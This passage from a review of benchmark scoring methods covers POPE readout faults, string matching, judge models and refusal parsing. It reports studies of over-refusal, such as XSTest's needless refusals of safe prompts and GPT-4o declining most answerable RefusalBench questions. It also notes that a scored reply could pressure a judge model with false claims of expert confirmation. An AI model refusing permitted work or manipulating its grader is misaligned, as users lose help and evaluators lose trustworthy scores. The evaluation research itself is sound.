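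## POPE: the same yes/no answers under different readouts

In the Labor Day example, the software read the model's verdict correctly, but the verdict was wrong. The best-documented case of the opposite problem comes from POPE, a yes/no test for models that accept images. On POPE, the same answers can get different scores depending on how the software reads them.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) measures object hallucination, the tendency of a model to report objects that are not in an image. Li, Du and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) because an earlier measure needed elaborate matching rules to find object names in free-form captions. That measure's results for some models also roughly doubled when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption". POPE asks "Is there a {object} in the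 image?" and expects "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues argued that these answers were easy to identify without complex rules, though they acknowledged that models occasionally use neither word.

### Questions and measures

The test uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators marked 80 types of object. Each photograph has three questions about present objects and three about absent objects. POPE's three versions, called splits, differ only in the choice of absent objects.

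| Split | Absent objects in the questions |
|---|---|
| Random | Any objects missing from the photograph |
| Popular | The most common objects in the dataset that are missing from the photograph |
| Adversarial | The missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph |

In the adversarial split, for example, a photograph of a kitchen without a refrigerator may come with a question about a refrigerator. Each split has 3,000 questions, half with the reference label "yes" and half with "no". *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For the "no" labels, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models considerably.

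POPE's main measure is F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about a present object, a false positive (FP) is a "yes" about an absent one, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about a present one. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes".

`precision = TP / (TP + FP)`

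`recall = TP / (TP + FN)`

`F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)`

`yes-rate = (TP + FP) / number of questions`

F1 leaves out true negatives, the correct "no" answers, so it treats "yes" and "no" unequally. A program that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions in a split has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives.

`F1 = (2 × 1,500) / (2 × 1,500 + 1,500 + 0) = 0.6667`

On POPE, a program that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.6667, one that always answers "no" has no true positives and scores 0, and one that answers by coin toss scores about 0.5. All three have an accuracy of about 50%. If a readout counts every unparsed answer as "yes", a model can therefore reach an F1 of 0.6667 even if none of its answers can be parsed.

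This makes some of the original results hard to interpret. MultiModal-GPT, an early image model, had a yes-rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.6667 on the popular and adversarial splits. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl had yes-rates above 97% on those splits and only slightly higher F1 scores. Li and colleagues concluded that the three models were overconfident. They may have been, but a readout that defaults to "yes" would produce the same figures from replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

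Li and colleagues compared POPE answers with the captions that models wrote for the same images. InstructBLIP, for example, answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. But they checked only two models, which had a more even mix of yes and no answers, so the comparison does not show whether the other three models' answers match their captions.

The POPE paper's evidence that the benchmark is insensitive to the wording of the question has a similar weakness. LLaVA's F1 varied only between 0.6667 and 0.6865 across four wordings, but a model that says "yes" almost every time will score close to 0.6667 whatever the wording.

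### Two tokens that the model never produced

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, audited the readout. They had planned to test a method for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later LLaVA model with about 7 billion parameters, and began by measuring the unmodified model. Its F1 on the adversarial split was 0.8221, higher than the baselines of 0.7354, 0.7930 and 0.8100 in three papers they wanted to use for comparison. In the evaluation code, they found a readout that compares the scores of only two tokens.

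A model's vocabulary is a numbered list of its possible tokens. The same word can appear several times, because a capital letter or a space in front makes it a different token. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has eight tokens for "yes" and "no".

| Word | Number without a leading space | Number with a leading space |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3582 | 4874 |
| Yes | 8241 | 3869 |
| no | 1217 | 694 |
| No | 3782 | 1939 |

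The prompt ends with a label and a colon that mark the start of the model's reply. A space normally follows a colon, and in this vocabulary the space is part of the next word's token. LLaVA-1.5 also capitalised its answers. Across the 9,000 questions in the three splits, its first token was "Yes" with a leading space 3,893 times, "No" with a leading space 5,107 times, and never any of the other six.

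The two-token readout looked for the lower-case words without a space.

`verdict = "yes" if score(3582) > score(1217), else "no"`

Both tokens scored lower than another token on every question, but the software could still compare the two with each other, so it returned a verdict each time and gave no sign of a fault. Jayakumar and Thilak attribute the mismatch to the leading space, although the capital letter alone would have caused it.

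Their replacement covers all eight tokens.

`verdict = "yes" if (highest "yes" score) > (highest "no" score), else "no"`

The model was set to write its highest-scoring token, which was always one of the eight. So apart from rare ties, this rule gives the answer the model wrote.

### Rebuilding the two scores

On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 1,356 times and was right 1,174 times. It answered "no" 1,644 times and was right 1,318 times. The two-token readout kept every "yes" but misread 924 of the "no" answers as "yes". Of these, 660 were about absent objects and became false positives. The other 264 were about objects that were present, so the model's wrong answers were scored as correct.

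| | Eight tokens | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,174 | 1,174 + 264 = 1,438 |
| False positives | 182 | 182 + 660 = 842 |
| False negatives | 326 | 326 − 264 = 62 |
| True negatives | 1,318 | 1,318 − 660 = 658 |
| Precision | 0.8658 | 0.6307 |
| Recall | 0.7827 | 0.9587 |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 69.9% |

These counts give both F1 values.

`F1 with eight tokens = (2 × 1,174) / (2 × 1,174 + 182 + 326) = 2,348 / 2,856 = 0.8221`

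`F1 with two tokens = (2 × 1,438) / (2 × 1,438 + 842 + 62) = 2,876 / 3,780 = 0.7608`

F1 fell by 6.13 points, where a point is 0.01, while accuracy fell by 13.2 points. F1 fell less because the extra "yes" answers raised recall and the lost true negatives do not enter its formula directly.

The readout turned "no" into "yes" for 81.0% of the present objects that the model had missed, but for only 50.1% of the absent objects that it had correctly rejected. The scores of the two unused tokens therefore seem to partly reflect which answer the model leaned toward. Jayakumar and Thilak saved only which of the two scores was higher, so they could not measure how strongly the scores reflect this leaning. This partial signal also makes the fault harder to notice, since an F1 of 0.7608 is plausible for a weaker model.

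The size of the error depends on the questions.

| Split | F1, two tokens | F1, eight tokens | Difference in points | Correct "no" answers misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.7608 | 0.8221 | 6.13 | 50.1% |
| Popular | 0.7961 | 0.8498 | 5.37 | 40.9% |
| Random | 0.8397 | 0.8713 | 3.16 | 30.7% |

Evaluators need the individual answers to correct old scores, and can't apply a standard correction. When Jayakumar and Thilak applied the adversarial split's misreading rates to the random split, they got an F1 of 0.7761 instead of the observed 0.8397.

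### Four other models

The audit then applied four readouts to four more image models. Two of the readouts reused LLaVA-1.5's token numbers. Another used the numbers for "yes" and "no" from each model's own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The last had the model write up to six tokens and searched the text for the first "yes" or "no". These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split.

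| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | The model's own tokens | Text parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7608 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.6667 | 0.0000 | 0.8521 | 0.8521 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.7074 | 0.8183 | 0.8183 | 0.6667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.7754 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.6674 | 0.0000 | 0.8457 | 0.8457 |

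InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 use the same token numbers as LLaVA-1.5, so the eight-token list still worked. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL have different vocabularies, in which those numbers stand for other pieces of text. Comparing the scores of these unrelated pieces of text gave "yes" on all or nearly all questions with the two-token list, for an F1 of about 0.6667, and "no" with the eight-token list, for an F1 of 0. Neither readout measured anything about the models, even though an F1 of 0.6667 looks respectable. Accuracy would have been about 50% in both cases.

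The eight-token list had fixed the problem for LLaVA-1.5. Looking up the tokens separately for each model, instead of reusing that list, avoided the failure, and F1 then stayed between 0.80 and 0.92 for all five models on all three splits.

Text parsing gave identical scores for every model except InstructBLIP, which scored 0.6667 on all three splits. According to Jayakumar and Thilak, the text their software recovered from InstructBLIP did not begin with the answer, so the parser took its "yes" or "no" from the wrong place. The fault lay in this setup rather than in text parsing generally, since Li and colleagues had also matched words in the replies and their InstructBLIP model scored 0.7845 on the adversarial split.

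Jayakumar and Thilak recommend reading token scores, using token IDs from the model's own tokenizer. This suits models that start almost every reply with "yes" or "no", but not one that starts with "The image shows". They also recommend recording the first token the model produces and checking about 100 replies before the full test, which helps show whether the method suits the model.

### Comparison with published gains

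Jayakumar and Thilak collected results from six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the adversarial split, the gains were 0.70, 0.80, 0.96, 1.60, 5.76 and 10.81 points. Changing the readout alone moved F1 by 6.13 points, more than five of the six methods did. The papers also report different baselines for the unmodified model, ranging from 73.54 to 82.07 points.

The comparison does not show that the published gains are false. None of the six papers states its readout, and Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish which one any of them used. If a paper's scores came from parsing written answers, the two-token fault may not affect them. The baselines may also differ because of the prompt or the model's numerical precision. Jayakumar and Thilak had compressed LLaVA-1.5 to fit on a laptop's graphics card, so they did not use their own 82.21 to calculate "corrected" gains for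 other papers.

Their failed experiments show how mixing readouts could make a change that lowers F1 appear to raise it. They tried nine ways of adjusting the model's "yes" and "no" scores, and all nine lowered F1, to between 0.8104 and 0.8171. Compared with the two-token baseline of 0.7608, all nine would have appeared to raise F1 by about five points or more.

Using the same readout before and after a change removes this error. A faulty readout could still distort the measured gain. The two-token rule misreads only "no" answers, so a method that makes the model say "no" more often could increase the number of misread answers.

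### How text parsers treat hedges

Researchers who parse written answers avoid the token problem but have to decide how to handle replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no". Li and colleagues supplied an evaluation script with POPE. A widely used version keeps only the text before the first full stop, deletes its commas and splits it into words.

`verdict = "no" if any word is "No", "no" or "not", else "yes"`

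The script has no category for unparsed answers. An empty reply counts as "yes", and so does "I can't tell".

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent rule with four steps. It first checks whether the reply starts with "yes" or "no". If not, it looks for phrases such as "there is no", "cannot see" and "there is a". It then searches for the first "yes" or "no" that appears as a whole word, and marks the reply "unknown" if it finds none.

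The table applies both rules to possible replies to "Is there a dog in the image?", assuming the four-step rule uses only the phrases listed above.

| Reply | A human reader's verdict | POPE script | Four-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" | no, with some doubt | no | unknown |
| "Possibly" | yes, with considerable doubt | yes | unknown |
| "I'm not sure" | none | no | unknown |
| "It's hard to tell" | none | yes | unknown |
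| "I cannot see the image clearly" | none | yes | no |
| "There is a slight chance" | no, with some doubt | yes | yes |

The POPE script handles the first two hedges sensibly, but it gives opposite verdicts to "I'm not sure" and "It's hard to tell", which mean much the same. The four-step rule is better at detecting replies with no clear answer, but its list of phrases can still cause errors, such as classifying a complaint about a blurred image as a denial that the dog is there.

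Replies marked "unknown" still need a scoring rule, because F1 is computed here from yes/no answers. Counting them as "no", for example, gives the model credit whenever the object is absent. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how they scored unknown replies or how many there were.

That information would help explain one of their results. They report an accuracy of 50.80% and an F1 of 0.0340 for Qwen2-VL-7B on the adversarial split, while Jayakumar and Thilak measured an F1 of 0.8457. If both of the first two figures were calculated from all 3,000 questions, the software recorded "yes" only 28 times, and 26 of those answers were correct. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the model's answers, but a parser that counted unrecognized replies as "no" could also produce these figures.

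Another part of their experiment favours the first explanation. A second model checked whether the replies were correct. Across the three splits, it rejected 47.6% of Qwen2-VL's replies, close to the 49.2% that the parser scored as wrong. For LLaVA-1.5, the shares were 14.0% and 14.2%. The parser therefore seems to have read the replies more or less correctly, and the fault probably arose earlier, perhaps in how Qwen2-VL received the prompt or the image.

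Nguyen and colleagues' correction method then raised Qwen2-VL's F1 to 0.7617, a gain of 72.77 points. The corrected score is still 8.4 points below the one Jayakumar and Thilak measured for the uncorrected model, so most of the gain probably came from repairing a faulty baseline.

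## Paraphrased and badly formatted answers across 36 models

Jayakumar and Thilak examined five image models on one type of question. String matching also produces scoring errors for text models on many other tasks, even when the prompt tells them how to format their answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer.

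A regular expression extracted the text after this marker, and the software compared it with the reference answer using a task-specific method.

| Task type | Benchmarks | What the model had to give | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 6, including MMLU | The letter of an option | Exact match |
| Context extraction | 4, including HotpotQA | Words copied from a passage | ROUGE-L |
| Open mathematics | 5, including GSM8K | A number or expression | Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equal |

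ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, even if other words come in between. P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and R is its length divided by the length of the reference answer.

`ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)`

With a cut-off of 0.5, the researchers' default for scores between 0 and 1, this measure can fail correct answers written as full sentences. "The largest island in Fiji is Viti Levu" scores 0.40 against the reference "Viti Levu". The measure can also pass wrong answers. "12 March 1985" scores 0.67 against the reference "12 March 1984".

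To estimate how many replies were actually correct, the researchers had Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large Nvidia model, label each reply using the question and the reference answer. Eleven people checked a sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 annotations agreed with Nemotron's labels. Over half of the 80 disagreements involved ambiguous or long-winded answers. The rest came about equally from human and model errors in reading the reply.

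The losses below are measured against Nemotron's labels, not human ones. An error rate of about 2.5% is too low to explain a loss of 20 or 30 percentage points, but differences of one or two points may mean little.

### Unparsed answers and failed comparisons

The table separates the points that models lost because the rule found no answer from those they lost because the comparison failed.

| Model and task type | Change in accuracy | From unparsed answers | From comparison | Average change in rank |
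|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 1B, context extraction | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | down 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, context extraction | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |

When asked "What is the ISA?", Llama-3 1B correctly explained that the letters stood for Identity Structure Analysis, but the software could not parse the answer because it lacked the marker "Final answer:". Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and wrote the marker followed by 45, but wrapped the number in formatting commands that draw a box around it. The software compared this with the reference, a plain 45, and rejected it.

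Larger models generally followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B was an exception. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule found no answer in 92.1% of its replies, against 18.5% for the 8B version. The 70B model lost 71.5 points to these failures, so most of its unparsed replies contained the right answer.

A high rate of unparsed answers does not always lower accuracy, because a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the rule can find it. The rule found no answer in 53.3% of Llama-3 8B's replies to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but this did not change the model's accuracy.

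String matching can also raise a score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the accuracy of Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, by 5.8 points. String matching disagreed with Nemotron on 8.5% of the answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 7% that Nemotron rejected and rejected about 1% that Nemotron accepted. Either string matching accepted wrong answers or Nemotron rejected correct ones.

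A large drop in score lowers a model's rank only if other models drop less. Gemma-3 27B lost more points on context extraction than Qwen-3 32B did on multiple choice, but it fell only about two places because most other models also lost heavily there. On multiple choice, many models lost almost nothing, so Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places out of 36. On GPQA alone, it fell 26 places.

### Short verdicts

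FEVER was not among the 15 benchmarks, so the sizes of these losses do not apply to it. The multiple-choice tasks are the closest comparison because they also have a small set of fixed answers. Qwen-3 32B's results show that a fixed set does not prevent errors. A reply of "Final answer: No, it is Viti Levu" would fail exact match, just as a letter followed by extra text would.

The context-extraction losses are less relevant to fact verification. Many of them arose because a model wrote more words than the reference contained, but a verdict can be a single word. An evaluator can also list acceptable synonyms for each verdict, such as "false" and "incorrect" for "refuted", but can't do so for answers that could be any phrase in a passage.

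These tasks mostly avoid the accidental matches that occur when searching for "no", because an option's letter rarely appears after a marker by chance.

### A comparison with human marking

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a language model for European languages, includes a smaller test in which three models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with instructions to include "the answer is X" in their replies. One person marked each of the 1,200 replies against the reference answer. A regular expression and three judge models scored the same replies, and the judges' decisions were averaged. These are the accuracies in per cent on two of the benchmarks.

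| Benchmark and model | Regular expression | Judge models | Human marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU, Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 | 93 |

On MMLU, the regular expression put Gemma one point ahead of Qwen, while human marking put it five points behind. A five-point gap on 100 questions could be due to chance, but the judge models also scored Qwen higher on the whole benchmark, by 84.0% to 80.4%. The two methods differed more on GSM8K, where the regular expression put Gemma at least 23 points ahead of both Llama and Qwen, while human marking put it one point ahead of Llama and three ahead of Qwen.

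Across the four benchmarks, the judges' scores correlated with the human marks at over 0.96 for every model. The regular expression's correlation ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, reaching 1.00 only for Gemma, whose answers followed the expected format on three of the four benchmarks.

The size of the error depends on the prompt and the extraction rule as well as the model. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 32B lost 27.9 points on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K. In the paper *EuroLLM-22B*, the same model lost 6 points on MMLU and 31 on GSM8K. Because the error varies this much, no standard correction would work, as on POPE. The studies are not fully independent, since several institutions took part in both and both used a Nemotron model as a judge, but the human marks make the second a useful check on the first.

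### Repairing the rule

The easiest remedy is to read the rejected answers and fix the rule. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* did this for the multilingual mathematics benchmark whose extraction function misread "1.000". The new function took the last number in the reply, handled local separators, and converted Bengali digits. On the same replies, GPT-5's accuracy in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0%, and Gemma-3 27B's accuracy in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. GPT-5's English score stayed at 97.6%, so the faulty rule had understated its accuracy in French but not in English.

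The researchers warn that the new rule would need revision for other tasks. *EuroLLM-22B* objects that writing the best rule for each model would be slow and tedious. This objection is weaker for a yes/no test, which has far fewer possible answers, but someone still has to read a sample of replies from every model.

### A small trained classifier

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise correct answers. They fine-tuned EuroBERT, a model with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples, each containing a question, a reply, a reference answer and Nemotron's label. The classifier reads the question, reply and reference answer and returns the probability that the reply is correct.

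The table shows how often each scorer agreed with Nemotron's labels, in per cent. The middle column is for a combined method that uses the classifier only if the regular expression finds no answer.

| Task type | Regular expression | Regular expression, then classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Context extraction | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Open mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

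The combined method recovers little of the lost accuracy, because it still uses string comparison whenever the rule finds an answer. An evaluator who sends only unparsed replies to a better scorer would therefore miss most of the errors.

The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time, and a version trained on a tenth of the data did about as well on multiple choice and mathematics. The classifier's scores varied little when the researchers left a model's replies out of the training data, which suggests that it can score replies from new models.

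These figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Nemotron produced both the labels it was trained on and the labels it was tested against. The classifier may have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes. When the researchers adjust for this, assuming that Nemotron's errors are independent of the classifier's, they estimate that the classifier would agree with people on about 95% of multiple-choice answers instead of 97.7%.

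The classifier also sometimes did worse than the regular expression. It correctly judged 17 of Ministral-3 3B's answers to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, while the regular expression correctly judged 24. The classifier's training data contained no fact-verification tasks, so it would need testing before anyone relied on it to recognise "That is incorrect, it is Viti Levu" as a match for "refuted".

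### Judge models with and without the reference answer

A general-purpose language model can judge answers without special training, but it is much more reliable when given the reference answer. It then only has to check whether the reply and the reference mean the same thing. Otherwise, it has to determine whether the reply is true, which may be as hard as answering the question.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use the term answer matching for having a language model grade a reply against a reference answer. They compared this with grading without the reference, using a model's replies to the hardest problems in MATH. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which adjusts for chance much like the kappa for FEVER's annotators. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer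 and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

This test used Math-Verify as its standard of correctness. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the same program for their comparisons in mathematics but reported that many of those comparisons failed. The two studies probably differed in how they extracted answers and passed them to the program, since even a good comparison tool can fail if its input contains unexpected formatting.

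Chandak and colleagues also tested answers in ordinary language. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA and had people mark the replies of four leading models. The final comparison was limited to the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer. Recent judge models given the reference answer agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is much better than the judges' modest correlations with human ratings on AVeriTeC, where they had to compare whole sets of evidence.

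Unaided judges did worse, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Scores from such judges therefore tend to be too high, whereas scores from strict string matching are usually too low.

A judge without the reference label is a particularly poor choice for FEVER. It may classify "Shakira is Canadian" as false and credit the answer "no", although FEVER's label is "not enough information". The score would then measure agreement with the judge instead of with the benchmark. If the judge receives the claim, the reference label and a definition of each label, it only has to identify which verdict the reply gives.

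The filtering removed more than half of the questions, many of which had several acceptable answers or made little sense without the options. The answer-matching results do not apply to such questions unless the benchmark lists every acceptable answer. This limit matters less for a FEVER verdict, which has one reference label, than for a free-form correction.

The judge must also be capable enough. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, a 600-million-parameter Qwen-3 model correctly judged only 50.2% of replies on one multiple-choice science test, even though it had the reference answer. The 14-billion-parameter version correctly judged 99.1%. Asking judges to reason before deciding did not improve their accuracy.

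Using a judge need not make evaluation much more expensive. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote shorter replies when they saw no answer options, which saved enough to pay for most judges. Evaluators who already use short free-form questions would not save money this way, but a judge that returns one word is still cheap compared with a model that writes a long explanation.

### Judges that change their decisions

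A judge can have high average agreement and still make unstable individual decisions. *Jagged Judges*, a Meta study published in August 2026, tested nine leading models as judges of unsafe content, toxicity, AI-generated text and political replies. The researchers recorded each judge's initial decision, then challenged it with scripted messages that ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

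The judges changed 25–71% of their decisions when the researchers kept up these challenges for ten turns. On datasets with reference labels, 56–63% of the changes moved away from the correct label, so the judges became less accurate overall. When the researchers repeated the request, added random characters or reversed the order of two arguments, the judges changed only 2–9% of their decisions on average.

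The lower range is more relevant to benchmark scoring, because a judge normally rules once and nobody argues with it. Even that range may be too high for answer matching, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and the judges had no reference answer. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the share of decisions that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

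However, the reply being scored could put similar pressure on the judge. A model might write that several experts have confirmed its answer, or give two answers so that one is more likely to match. Chandak and colleagues did not test such attempts, but they suggest reporting a score that is harder to manipulate, such as multiple-choice accuracy, alongside the judge's score. A high result on only one would then raise suspicion.

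Using several judges can help find doubtful decisions. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine judges was the best predictor of whether a decision would change under pressure. An evaluator could accept unanimous decisions and have people check the rest, although judges can agree on a wrong answer.

### The case for strict formats

Like METEOR, string matching takes less compute than a judge model, and its scores are more repeatable and easier to check. Following a requested format is also a useful skill. If a fact-checking program needs the label "REFUTES" and the model writes a paragraph, the program may fail even though the paragraph is correct.

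Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that formatting matters but argue that it should not affect a measure of knowledge or reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* recommends measuring formatting separately with tests such as IFEval, which gives models explicit instructions, for example to avoid a certain word or write a set number of sections.

The results in *EuroLLM-22B* support this separation. On GSM8K, scoring with the regular expression lowered Llama-3.3-70B's result by 35 points, Qwen-3-32B's by 31 and Gemma-3-27B's by 11. Gemma lost the least but scored slightly lower than the other two on IFEval, with 80.7% against 81.9% for Qwen and 82.8% for Llama. It should have scored highest if the GSM8K losses reflected a general inability to follow instructions. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and judge models also scored these IFEval results, but failing to satisfy one regular expression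 seems to be a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions in general.

An evaluator can measure formatting and correctness separately on the same benchmark. For a yes/no test, the evaluator can report the share of replies in the requested format and the share with the right verdict in any wording. A developer who needs machine-readable output can look at both.

Strict formats can also change the answers themselves. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to write only the final-answer line, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when the models could reason first. They scored both versions with Nemotron, so the difference did not come from string matching. On MMLU, the strict prompt lowered accuracy only from 62.0% to 59.4%. Requiring a one-word answer may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on claims that a model can check from memory, but more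 on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

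## Refusals and abstentions in yes/no tests

A good scorer can recognise a verdict in unusual wording, but refusals and abstentions contain no verdict. A scorer that counts a refusal as "no" marks it correct if the claim is false and wrong if the claim is true. The result then depends on the proportion of true claims in the test rather than on the model's knowledge.

An abstention such as "I don't know" is about the model's own knowledge, whereas a model that refuses may know the answer. FEVER's NEI label is a verdict on the evidence, and a model can be confident of it and still be wrong. The table shows a sensible score for each of four replies, depending on the claim's reference label.

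| Reply | Type of reply | Reference label: NEI | Reference label: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The passage doesn't settle this" | NEI verdict | correct | incorrect |
| "I don't know" | abstention | no verdict | no verdict |
| "I can't discuss this topic" | refusal | no verdict | no verdict |
| "No, the claim is false" | refuted verdict | incorrect | correct |

An evaluator who records every reply without a verdict as NEI gives credit for refusals and abstentions on NEI claims.

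A reply such as "I can't tell" may mean that the passage doesn't settle the question or that the model doesn't know the answer. One solution is to ask the model for a reason. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages so that some questions no longer had a reliable answer. Models had to answer or return a code for the problem, such as missing or contradictory information. The code for missing information is close to FEVER's NEI, and neither covers refusals for policy reasons.

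The codes are easy to read, but models often chose the wrong one. On questions with a single passage, GPT-4o declined all but 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones. It identified the right problem only 54.1% of the time.

### A parser that looks for answers first

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave three models descriptions of 1,000 defendants and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", but some replies were refusals and others were "soft refusals", which objected to the question before answering it.

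A simple search for refusal phrases wrongly classified many soft refusals as refusals. Mallari and colleagues therefore wrote a parser with four steps:

1. Replace everything except letters with spaces, convert the text to lower case, and delete phrases in which "yes" or "no" is not an answer, such as "yes or no" and "there are no".
2. Look for wording that states an answer, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no". If it is there, return that answer.
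3. Look for refusal phrases, such as "I apologize", "I cannot" and "as an AI". If one is there, return "refuse".
4. Return the first "yes" or "no" in the text, or "refuse" if there is neither.

In one soft refusal, GPT-4o explained at length that future behaviour is hard to predict, then wrote that if it had to choose, its response "would be 'yes'". The parser's second step finds this answer. Reversing steps 2 and 3 would not have changed the result, because the reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases. But if GPT-4o had added "I cannot predict anyone's future", a parser that checked for refusals first would have stopped at "I cannot" and missed the "yes".

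The parser first deletes "yes or no" to avoid the opposite mistake, reading a refusal as an answer. For example, "A yes or no answer would be irresponsible" is a refusal that contains none of the listed phrases, so without the deletion the last step would return "yes".

The second step's phrases for a negative answer include "is no", which occurs inside the refusal phrase "it is not appropriate". Unless the search requires whole words, the parser would label that refusal "no". The published outline does not specify whole words, but Mallari and colleagues inspected the results and described precision and recall as near-perfect for all three labels, without giving figures.

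The parser returns "refuse" when it can't find an answer, so the refusal rate also includes empty replies and paraphrases such as "They probably will". This is still better than defaulting to "yes", as the POPE script does.

### Phrase lists compared with human labels

Mallari and colleagues adapted their phrase list from XSTest, a test of needless refusals. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. They read every reply and classified it as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model both refuses and answers. They also tried a string search that counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "as an AI" or a similar phrase. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent.

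| Model | Full refusals, by hand | Partial refusals, by hand | Refusals, by string search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14.0 | 15.6 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The string search ranked the models in the same order as the human readers did, but its rates were less reliable. It overstated GPT-4's total refusal rate by nearly five percentage points. One reply it wrongly counted as a refusal gave helpful advice about disposing of a dead pet and began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". The search can also miss refusals in unfamiliar wording. On a comparison set of unsafe prompts, it found refusals in 7.5% of Mistral 7B's replies, whereas the readers found full or partial refusals in 36%.

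*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with new replies to the XSTest prompts. Phrase matching agreed with the human label on 90.0% of the replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. These figures cover only replies on which the annotators agreed. When the researchers included the disputed replies and used the majority label, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. The disputed replies mostly asked for clarification or gave partial help, so some of the disagreement comes from the replies themselves rather than the scorer.

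String matching can miss refusals because of the shape of an apostrophe. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, counted refusals to prompts about Americans and North Koreans, such as requests for advice on housing assistance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search pattern matched "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals with a curly one, all on prompts about North Koreans. It gave counts of 38 and 33, a ratio of 1.15.

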